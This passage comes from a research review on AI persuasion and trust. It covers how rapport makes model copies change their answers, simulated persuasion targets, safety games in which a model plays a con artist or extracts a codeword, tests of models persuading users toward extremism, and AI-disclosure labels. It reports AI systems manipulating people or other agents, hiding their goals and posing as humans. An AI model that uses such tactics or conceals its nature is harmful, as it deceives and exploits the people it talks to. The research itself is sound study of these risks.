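In the basic version, the two copies first exchanged three messages each of small talk, for example about digital art. One copy then challenged the other's view on an unrelated question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere. The researchers had recorded the model's default answer in advance, and they counted the challenge as successful if the answer changed. The challenge for each question had the same wording with or without the small talk.

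Without any preparation, the challenge changed an average of 58% of answers to 434 disputed factual and practical questions, and 39% of answers about which of two politicians had done more good. Preparation raised these rates. The researchers tried 24 versions of it, and the table gives the range of average gains, in percentage points, for each kind:

| Preparation | Disputed questions | Politicians |
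|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 15.5 to 18.1 | 5.4 to 9.9 |
| A ready-made friendly script | 9.3 to 16.1 | −0.2 to 8.7 |
| Instructions describing a relationship | 1.2 to 20.0 | 1.1 to 17.1 |
| Such instructions and small talk | 16.9 to 25.4 | 8.5 to 16.4 |

The smallest gains in the third row came from instructions that mentioned only that the other party was an AI. Describing a relationship, such as a long collaboration, had a much larger effect. Small talk produced similar gains whether it used humour, empathy or compliments.

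Given that similarity, friendliness may not have been the cause. The comparison was with a fresh conversation, not an equally long neutral chat, so it can't rule out that having any conversation first makes a model more likely to change its answer. But the instructions describing a relationship worked without small talk, which suggests that the relationship mattered to some extent.

Buyl and colleagues also measured trust in two more familiar ways. The models answered an 18-item questionnaire designed for couples, and they played 36 investment games, in which a player can entrust money to a partner who may return some of it. The preparations that raised questionnaire scores most did not make the models easiest to persuade, although they should have if all three methods measured the same thing. Correlations with persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13 for questionnaire scores and from −0.26 to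 −0.04 for investments. With only 24 versions, correlations this small are compatible with no relationship.

DeepSeek is the clearest example. Small talk made it much easier to persuade but barely changed its questionnaire answers. When larger sums were at stake, it invested less after the small talk. A developer who tested the model only with questionnaires and investment games would have missed this weakness.

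"Trust" here is a label for behaviour. Trust in the usual sense involves vulnerability, but a model that invests an imaginary $100,000 has nothing to lose, and in these experiments it had no memory once the session ended. Buyl and colleagues say they do not claim that models have trust in a psychological sense. They suspect that high questionnaire scores partly reflect sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

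The persuasion result matters for systems in which agents work together, because one agent might talk another into something harmful, but it doesn't transfer easily to people. When Costello and colleagues removed most of the rapport from an AI's conversations with conspiracy believers, the AI did not become detectably less persuasive. Models may respond more to a friendly preamble than people do.

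### A target with explicit beliefs

To check whether simulated targets behave like people, researchers need conversations with real people for comparison. Moore and colleagues used conversations from PersuasionTrace, in which participants rated their agreement with a statement after every message. They compared people with an ordinary simulated target, a language model instructed to reply as a participant and report its agreement. They also built a target whose opinions follow from a belief network.

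A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, stores how likely the target thinks several claims are and how each affects the others. Take a network with three claims, or nodes. The statement under discussion is that social media are making people stupid. The other two nodes are that social media shorten attention spans and that school courses protect people from the harm. With invented numbers, the target's agreement with the statement might depend on the other two like this:

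| | Courses protect people | Courses don't protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spans are shrinking | 60% | 90% |
| Attention spans are not shrinking | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the target starts out 40% sure that attention spans are shrinking and 50% sure that courses help. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives 45% agreement with the statement.

The persuader now describes research on attention. The program treats this as evidence and multiplies by 1.5 the odds that attention spans are shrinking. The odds rise from 2:3 to 1:1, which raises the probability from 40% to 50% and agreement with the statement to 50%. If the persuader then argues equally well that courses don't work, belief in the courses falls from 50% to 40%, and agreement rises to 53%.

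In the full system, a language model splits each message into separate claims, a fixed rule updates the network, and the language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Some targets respond more to logic, others to emotion or authority. If a persuader only repeats that social media make people stupid, the message contains little evidence, so the target's opinion should hardly move.

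One language model proposed the related beliefs in the networks, and another supplied the probabilities by predicting how an American adult would answer. The networks make the target more orderly than an ordinary language model, but its picture of human beliefs still comes from language models rather than surveys of people.

### How the targets compared with people

Moore and colleagues tested the belief network, the ordinary target, and a third target that was an ordinary language model with a description of the network in its instructions. In the table, all results except human-likeness are in points on a 100-point agreement scale:

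| | Human-likeness score | Extra movement with naive persuader | Gap between arguing for and against | Average error in matching people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | not tested | not tested | 15.1 |
| Belief network | 81.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | +7.6 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Model with network description | 64.2 | +9.8 | 23.6 | 14.5 |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how human each target seemed, based on the conversation and the target's changing ratings. The belief network scored about as well as real people, while the two prompted models scored far lower. But GPT-5.4 is from the same family as the model that wrote the belief network's replies, so it may have favoured a familiar style. The score also doesn't measure how well a target predicts what a human would do. The paper reports 50 conversations in each group but draws the human ones from a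 group of only 32, so some may have been counted more than once.

The naive persuader was a program that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Both prompted models' ratings moved further in response to this program than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's rating moved by 89 points after bare repetition, but by less than one point after GPT-5's arguments. The researchers never tried the naive persuader on people, so the size of the human response is unknown, though it is hard to imagine many people reacting this way.

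The prompted models were also easier to push in one direction than the other. When the target with a network description started out almost certain that felons should not regain the vote, GPT-5 moved it by 92 points, but GPT-5 could not move it at all when it started out almost certain that they should. A study with such a target might mistake the target's bias for an effect of the persuader.

The last column is the strongest reason for caution about the belief network. The researchers started each simulation from a real participant's beliefs and compared the result with the beliefs of people who had started from similar ones. The belief network was off by 14.3 points on average and the ordinary model by 14.5. Using one real person to predict another gave an error of 15.1. So the belief network's large lead in human-likeness did not make its predictions noticeably better, at least for the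 single statement tested. Moore and colleagues treat the comparison as a pilot.

The choice of target strongly affected which persuader looked best. The researchers tested five recent language models and the naive persuader, each in 405 conversations per target. The naive persuader came first against the model with a network description, second against the ordinary model and last against the belief network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the belief network than against the other two targets. A company that trained a persuader on a prompted model might therefore teach it to repeat itself, and a safety team that tested persuaders on one might rank the wrong system as the most dangerous.

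*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found a similar dependence on the target. Human persuaders did better than language models against a scripted, perfectly rational program when persuaders had to discover its preferences. The researchers then replaced the program with people, because people might volunteer what they value or respond to appeals to emotion or authority. They concluded that models can persuade without working out what is in the other party's mind. Testing only against the rational program would have made the models look like poor persuaders.

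A better check would be to test the same persuaders on people and on simulated targets and see whether the persuaders rank in the same order with both. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a simpler check for single messages. It shows models arguments from an online debating forum where the original readers had recorded whether an argument changed their mind, then compares the models' answers with the readers'.

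Neither approach would validate a simulated version of Dana, because the data don't include any friendships. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their belief network doesn't model trust in a relationship. The network could help researchers study why an argument works, but not whether a week of kindness makes someone install an app.

### Whether a judge's score predicts a sale

Researchers may use a model to score the conversation even when the target is a real person. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked such scores against payments at a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents looking for a partner for their adult child.

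Claude Opus 4.6 rated seven qualities, each from 1 to 5, in 60 conversations between human sales staff and parents. According to payment records, 25 of these conversations led to a purchase. The overall score correlated with purchases at 0.27, which is better than chance but too weak to predict individual sales.

Some of the seven qualities correlated more strongly with purchases than the overall score, which averaged them all. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the parent needed and 0.35 for choosing the right moment to move forward. It was only 0.02 for remembering earlier parts of the conversation, and including weak predictors like this one lowered the overall score's correlation with purchases.

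Chen and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlation to the choice and weighting of the qualities, not to the accuracy of the judge. They may be right, but a judge that measured memory badly could produce the same result. Even the useful qualities may not have caused the sales. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily, which makes the salesperson look good at asking them.

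An earlier pilot with 14 conversations shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Most of the conversations with human staff came from completed sales, while the researchers had chosen those with an AI agent for how engaged the customers were. The AI conversations scored slightly higher but none led to a sale, which made higher quality seem to reduce sales. In the larger sample, which included only human staff, higher scores went with more sales.

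Persuasion research should check a model judge against the outcome being studied, such as whether people pay. A model may recognise warm, attentive messages very reliably, but that doesn't show that such messages get people to pay.

### Payment games in safety tests

AI laboratories used simulated targets in their safety tests before most of these studies appeared. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays a "mark" who has just received $100. According to Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay*, the con artist has to persuade the mark to donate some or all of the money during the conversation.

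OpenAI used the game in assessing its o1 models and published their safety report in September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that the mark paid about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. The drop may have occurred because the model refused to play a con artist more often, not because it had become less persuasive. The 25% figure also doesn't show how often people would have paid, since a different model playing the mark could have given a very different result.

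In a related game, MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword. According to figures from the same OpenAI report, quoted by Inspect Evals, GPT-4o succeeded in 30% of games and o1 in 40%, with 1,600 games per model.

Researchers can still use public versions of both games with models from any company, but laboratories seem to have lost interest in at least one of them. *Persuasion & manipulation*, an undated TakeOverBench page that tracks MakeMeSay results, listed no new result for 13 months. Its latest score was 60%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. The page calls for regular tests of new models on people instead.

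In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI avoids the problem of realistic targets by counting how often a model tries to persuade a simulated user of something harmful, whether or not the user gives in. Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported a later round of tests in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade on the most extreme topics, such as radicalisation, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request.

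The simulated user in this test only has to keep the conversation going, so it matters much less whether it changes its mind as a person would. The test can't show how persuasive Gemini 3 Pro would be, but a developer can decide without that information that a model should refuse to recruit extremists.

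## Perceived artificiality: four different complaints and their effects

The last premise of the argument for danger is that an agent's artificial nature does not undo its influence. That is hard to test as it stands, because people use "artificial" for four different complaints:

- the wording is stiff
- the speaker's interest seems insincere
- the speaker might be a machine
- the speaker is a machine, and the listener knows it

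A persuader can fix stiff wording by writing better, but better writing doesn't help when the listener already knows that the speaker is a machine. Researchers who ask only whether a conversation felt artificial can't tell which of these problems they have found.

### Telling the complaints apart

Suppose Marek reads his sister an apology written by a chatbot. She thinks he sounds like a letter from a bank, but she believes he is sorry and can see that he isn't a machine. An estate agent who chats easily about your children while glancing at his watch has the opposite problem. His wording is natural, but you don't believe he cares.

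You can also suspect that you're talking to a machine when the wording and the interest both seem fine. For example, you might exchange messages with Ruth, a witty and kind retired librarian who answers a question about Byzantine coins within a minute, and begin to wonder whether she is a chatbot. She isn't, but you may still hesitate before telling her anything personal.

Finally, people can know they are talking to an AI and have no complaint. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants who knew their advisor was an AI found it much more trustworthy than other participants found their human advisors.

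### Stiff wording and doubtful sincerity

Bi and colleagues report that conversations with SEAR, which suggests lines to an attacker wearing smart glasses, could seem "occasionally artificial". Two results support this. Three of the 60 participants (5%) chose the middle of the five-point scale when rating how sincere the other person's interest seemed, a rating that Bi and colleagues describe as occasional artificiality. One of the 13 written comments (7.7%) said that the dialogue sounded too artificial.

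The rating is about the speaker's interest, and the comment seems to be about the wording. The speaker was human, and neither the rating nor the comment shows whether anyone suspected a machine. When asked separately how natural the opening of the conversation was, six people (10%) found it slightly contrived.

Most participants had no complaint about sincerity. Thirty-four gave the top mark, 22 the next one down, and three the middle mark. Nobody chose the lowest mark, so the one remaining participant must have chosen 2, which fits the reported average of 4.48. With so few complaints, the true share of people who would give the middle mark could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Bi and colleagues report these ratings only for the full system, so an ordinary chat between strangers might seem insincere just as often.

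Yu and colleagues mention "occasional artificial phrasing" in the feedback on PhySE, the follow-up system, but don't say how many people complained. PhySE scored higher than SEAR for both sincerity and naturalness. If some people still found its wording artificial, that would suggest that wording and sincerity are separate problems. But the two studies probably had the same participants, so this may be the same comment reported for SEAR.

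Attackers could read PhySE's suggestions word for word or paraphrase them. Randomly assigning attackers to do one or the other would be a simple way to test the effect of stiff wording, but Yu and colleagues report no such comparison.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, randomly varied GPT-4o's style as it argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Half of the time it wrote in a neutral style, and half of the time it imitated the way people talk. The style did not significantly affect how much people's beliefs changed. This is good evidence that a persuader with strong facts doesn't need to sound human, at least in a short written exchange. It is weaker evidence about friendships, where people care more about how someone talks to them.

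There is less evidence on how much perceived insincerity weakens persuasion. The warm style that backfired in the flood-barrier experiment may have seemed insincere, but it may also have been irritating or unsuited to the topic.

### Doubts during the week of texting

In the week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues, some participants briefly doubted that the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One became suspicious because of "how nice and caring his answers are". Good writing can therefore arouse suspicion, so fixing stiff wording may create a different problem.

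Nearly all the doubters decided that their partner was human. The participant who had noticed the caring answers asked whether the partner was using AI to write them, and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. The agent also forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted simple excuses for such mistakes. Gressel and colleagues don't report how many people had doubts, so it is unclear how common this was.

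After the final trust ratings, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly. If everyone had guessed, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of at least 20 correct answers would have been about 6 in 100,000, so the participants must have had some clue.

### Why so many people recognised the agent

Gressel and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation to be hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know it. On their account, participants overlooked or excused the agent's oddities during the week, then reinterpreted them as clear signs of a machine. They point out that fraud victims often recognise warning signs only after the fraud comes to light.

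Alternatively, many participants may have noticed during the week that their partner was an AI and not minded. A chatbot in a university study posed no obvious danger, and they may have enjoyed its company. If they trusted a partner they believed to be an AI, the trust results would show that an AI can win trust openly, not that it can do so by passing as human.

The comments somewhat favour Gressel and colleagues. The participant who had asked about AI wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But one participant's surprise doesn't show whether the other 21 were surprised too.

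The result may not require a bias, because picking the AI out of two partners is much easier than becoming suspicious unprompted. Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that any new texting partner is an AI. An AI would be ten times as likely as a person to write the first partner's messages, and equally likely to write the second's. Your estimate for the first partner rises from 2% to about 17%, so you still think he is probably human. Then a researcher tells you that exactly one of the two is an AI. You now start from even odds, and the same messages raise the probability that he is the AI to 91%, which happens to be the share of participants who answered correctly.

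To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure suspicion before revealing anything. On the last day, after the trust ratings, they could ask how likely it is that each partner was following a script, using translation software, sharing the account with someone else, or an AI. Mixing the AI question with others would make it less of a hint. After the reveal, they would ask participants to recall their earlier answers:

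| Explanation | Suspicion before the reveal | Suspicion as recalled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Low | Higher than the original answer |
| An easier question | Low | Close to the original answer |
| People noticed and did not mind | High | High |

A comparison group with two human partners would show how often people suspect a human of being an AI. To find out whether people mind talking to an AI, the researchers could tell a random half of participants at the start that one named partner is an AI, then compare trust and app installations between the halves.

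The questionnaire in the texting study did cover some of this. It asked participants whether the news surprised them, whether they had been convinced that the partner was human, and whether knowing the truth would have changed their responses. Gressel and colleagues don't report the answers, and hindsight could have affected them because participants answered after the reveal.

### What an AI label does to an argument

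In disclosure experiments, researchers tell some people that they are dealing with an AI and compare them with people who are told something else or nothing. The best-known early result comes from a 2019 experiment with sales calls by Luo and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite in their study of the matchmaking service. Disclosing that the caller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. If 20 in 100 customers would otherwise have bought something, only about four would have after the disclosure.

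Later results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another, people considered an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

More recent experiments mostly find that labeling an argument as AI-generated barely changes how much it persuades people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The message was attributed to an expert AI, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Among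 participants shown a label, 95% believed the AI label and 89% believed the human one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that a prominent label made practically no difference to a live conversation. But the label gave people almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one. The experiment shows that reminding people of something they already know doesn't protect them, but it didn't test what happens when someone learns that a supposed human is a machine.

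Boissin and colleagues came closer to that case by introducing the same chatbot as either an AI or an "expert", which implied a human. People's beliefs changed by similar amounts in both groups. In their final comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group than the AI group (47.5% versus 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

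*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a clear penalty for labelling a chatbot as AI. Participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points with the human label and 7.9 with the AI label. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

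| Experiment | AI label compared with | Effect on persuasion (points) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | +0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency* | No label | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human label | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

The intervals are 95% intervals except in the third row, where the interval is 90%.

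The last result may be too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, and the reported statistics imply that about 182 remained. They excluded nobody from the AI group for the equivalent reason. People who see through a false identity may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them could make the human label look more persuasive than it was. The human label's lead would shrink from about 6 points to 4 if the 87 had moved as much as the AI group, and to less than 2 if they had not moved at all.

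Ballot and colleagues checked whether the excluded people differed from the rest. The two groups had similar starting beliefs, ages and education. They differed in gender, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect. These checks are useful, but they can't show how the 87 excluded people would have responded to the arguments. A safer analysis would include everyone, whatever they believed about their partner.

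A real penalty is still plausible. Participants saw the chatbot as less neutral when they knew it was an AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with health topics and that public opinion of chatbots has worsened since the study by Boissin and colleagues. No study has directly tested either suggestion yet.

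The recent experiments also don't refute the result from the sales calls. A customer can end a call as soon as a machine introduces itself, whereas the live experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency* required at least two rounds of conversation. A label that drives people away would have little effect there. The label experiments also measured opinions and beliefs, while the sales study counted purchases. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their petition study that an AI's effect on opinions poorly predicted its effect on signatures, so a label could reduce sales without changing opinions. But people in 2019 had little experience of capable chatbots, and the same disclosure might reduce sales far less today.

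### Labels on closeness and empathy

One hypothesis is that an AI label damages an emotional bond more than it weakens an argument. People can check an accident statistic no matter who supplied it, but they value kind words partly because somebody meant them.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people took part in a written exchange designed to create closeness quickly. Participants did not know that the replies had been written in advance, some by human partners and some by a language model. In emotional exchanges, they felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

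Other experiments kept the text the same and changed only its stated author. In one, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every participant received a sympathetic reply written by an AI. Participants found the reply more empathetic when it was labeled as coming from a human. The more they suspected that this human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it. Even some suspicion of AI help therefore seems to reduce the value of sympathy, although people may also have become suspicious because they found the reply unempathetic.

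*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment with human and AI replies. People generally felt better supported by the AI's replies, but they felt more heard when they believed a human had written them. With correct labels, AI and human replies were rated equally, because knowing that a reply came from an AI roughly cancelled the advantage of its better writing.

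This penalty doesn't make a bond with a known AI impossible. The same article mentions a study in which talking about feelings for 25 minutes had emotional and relational benefits, whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. Small talk with a known AI may even help a persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with one or two chatbots. One chatbot argued for better habits, and in some groups a second, introduced as a "dialogue agent", listened alongside the participant. Attitudes changed most when the second chatbot had first chatted with the participant and then agreed with the advice. However, the friendly chat was with the listening chatbot, not the persuader, and the study had no comparison group that believed it was talking to a human.

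### Emotion or measurement

Labels clearly reduced closeness and empathy but usually did not change how persuasive arguments were, which seems to fit the hypothesis. However, the studies of emotion asked people how close, heard or understood they felt, while the studies of argument measured how far people's opinions had moved. Labels may simply affect what people say about a speaker more than they affect anything else.

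Some evidence supports this second explanation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure halfway through the session, but their attitudes moved as much as before. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the ratings. The second explanation also fits the older experiment in which people thought less of an AI source but remained willing to use its advice.

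A label weakened an argument about COVID-19 theories, which counts against the hypothesis. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty when an AI imitates a personal, human-sounding appeal. That penalty would support the hypothesis, but they didn't test for it, because all four of their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion.

Testing whether AI labels weaken personal appeals more than practical arguments would require measuring the same outcome for both. An agent could ask everyone to install a harmless app, giving one group practical reasons and making a personal request to the other after several days of friendly talk. A random half of each group would be told that the agent is an AI. If this cut installations from 40% to 35% with practical reasons but from 40% to 15% with the personal request, the label would have weakened the personal appeal more. None of the label experiments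 described here measured what people did for an agent they had befriended.

These experiments also did not test late discovery. Suppose you learn on the sixth day that Dana, your friend from an online forum, is a program. You also learn that Dana has lied to you all week. A label at the start would have revealed only that Dana is a program, so the small effect of labels in most experiments doesn't mean that a later discovery would have a small effect too.

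### Disapproval of AI outreach

People can dislike being persuaded by AI without becoming harder to persuade. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue. Its representative was either a human or an AI chatbot, and the goal was either to inform people or to change their minds.

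The differences below are in points on a seven-point scale:

| Response | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Intention to avoid future contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
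| Outreach threatens my freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

Using AI mainly made the outreach seem improper, while trying to persuade mainly made it seem threatening. The researchers found no sign that AI made open persuasion look even worse, although they had expected it to. In Britain, some of the penalties for AI were smaller when the campaign was openly persuasive, perhaps because people already thought badly of it.

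Willingness to take part did not differ between AI and human outreach in either country. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to take part when the outreach came from an AI. A campaign might therefore use a chatbot to reach some people who would not talk to a canvasser, while damaging its reputation with others. But participants only read a short description and imagined the encounter, so their answers can't show how many people would reply to a real message or ignore it.

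In the live conversations of *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, adding an AI label did not make people judge the campaign more harshly. This is compatible with the disapproval of AI, because almost everyone knew about the chatbot, so all groups may have disapproved equally.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. The rule doesn't prescribe a design, so a company can use a banner, a spoken notice or something else. Gallegos and colleagues cite similar proposals in the United States, where members of Congress introduced bills on AI labels in 2023.

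The European rule addresses the fourth complaint, knowledge that the speaker is a machine. Disclosure would give Dana's target important information, but the people who run an agent like Dana are already committing fraud and are unlikely to follow a labelling rule. The rule may not cover a system like SEAR either. It applies to AI systems that interact directly with people, and SEAR's AI interacts with the attacker, who already knows about it, while the target hears only a human voice.

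A label also doesn't reveal what the system is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* therefore showed a third group the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to hide its goal. This fuller notice roughly halved the chatbot's effect on opinions. People who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so they didn't protect themselves by leaving early. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

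The researchers can't say which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose would make most people wary, and a milder notice such as "This chatbot represents a campaign" might have a much smaller effect. The effect could also fade once people see such notices every day.

European law already requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If they use personal data to select an audience, they must also explain the main criteria. These rules don't cover chatbots. The researchers propose a stronger rule for persuasive AI based on the same principle, with notices that are binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise describe a sales agent as a helpful assistant.
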